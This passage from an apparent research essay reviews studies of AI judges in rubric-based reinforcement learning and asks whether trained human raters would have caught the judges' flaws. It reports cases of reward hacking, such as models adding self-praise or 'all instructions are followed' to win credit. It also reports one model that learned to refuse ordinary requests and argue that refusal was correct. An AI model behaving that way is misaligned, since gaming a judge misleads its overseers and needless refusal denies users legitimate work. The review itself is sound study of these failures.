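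On answers that medical experts had marked, the weak judge had an F1 of 76.3% and the strong one 80.2%. In training, the weak judge wrongly credited roughly seven times as many criteria as the strong one, which would have been hard to predict from a gap of about four points in agreement with experts.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. During training on medical questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for the model rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Leaving out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut raised the score every time, reduced the fall to 16.4 points.

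A model trained on a judge's verdicts can start exploiting the judge's preferences early in training, or never do so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in a judge, such as one for answers that praise themselves. The model began to exploit six of the eight planted preferences after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. It found a preference sooner if the favoured feature already tended to occur in good answers. On HealthBench, the model whose judge favoured self-praise ended at 36.1%, below its starting score of 42.8%. With the same judge and no planted preference, it reached 47.4%.

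A model can learn to exploit a judge even when that judge agrees closely with a stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger judge, and their agreement with it reached an alpha of 0.88 to 0.90, above the usual threshold of 0.8. Models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first still learned to exploit them. The stronger judge also gave high ratings to models trained with judges that reasoned first, but one of those models had learned to refuse ordinary requests and get high scores by arguing that refusing was correct.

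### Would trained raters have caught it?

Anybody would notice a chatbot that refuses to write an essay and praises itself, so we can learn little about rater training from those failures. They come from weaknesses in the AI judges that human raters don't share.

The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found are closer to what raters learn to avoid. In about a third of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, even though its prompt said to pass an answer only if it met every part. A trained rater would probably have caught many of these cases, but so would a careful new rater with the same instructions. The evidence is indirect because experts did not mark the trained model's answers. On other answers, the three stronger models' unanimous rejections matched experts' verdicts fairly well, with an F1 of about 80%.

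Another of their results looks more like a missing convention. Even with the stronger judge, three leading models chose the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions when they marked by the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The prompt for judging overall quality included a specific warning against long lists with errors, which may have widened the gap. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% for avoiding faults. A rater who had learned to recognise padding would probably have objected, although a rule against padding is also easy to write down. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing such defects in rubrics before training starts.

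*AdvancedIF*, a 2025 paper from Meta by He, Li and colleagues, comes closest to testing raters' knowledge. The team trained a judge on expert raters' verdicts and reasons, which raised its F1 against the raters' verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728. They report that the untrained judge was easier for models to exploit, but they support this with an example rather than a measurement. The training may also have taught the judge to check criteria more carefully rather than anything specific to those raters, since OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without it. When models started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", the team stopped this by adding two written criteria.

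Researchers have shown that models exploit systematic errors in judges, sometimes severely, but not how much of the harm comes from judges that lack what raters learn in training.

### Comparisons with human feedback

Human raters have exploitable habits too. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to learn the raters' preference for length and formatting. Raters can also cause problems by following their instructions faithfully, as Anthropic's raters probably did when its early model became evasive.

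AI judges are also more consistent than people and don't get tired. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) credits this for the good results of AI feedback. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), people had no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback for summaries and helpful dialogue, but rated the AI-feedback models as more harmless. The *Technical Survey* also describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the reverse. If that is right, switching to an AI judge removes random errors that mostly slow training but may add systematic errors that misdirect it.

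These comparisons are good evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback on some general tasks. But a convention that matters in 2% of answers would hardly affect an average preference, and evaluators who never learned the convention wouldn't notice a model breaking it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says researchers have not fully established where AI feedback does better, and that later work gives a more nuanced picture than the early successes.

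The repair company could measure how missing conventions affect its chatbot. It would give one judge the manual and an otherwise identical judge the manual plus the team lead's rulings. Each judge would pick the best of 64 answers to each of the same 200 questions, and trained raters would score the picks without knowing which judge had made them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward's accuracy matters most on the highest-ranked answers, which this test also covers. If the first judge picked answers with unchecked assumptions for 100 questions and the second for only 10, the missing ruling would account for most of the problem. If both picked about 100, the judge would have some other weakness, and adding rulings to its prompt would not fix it.
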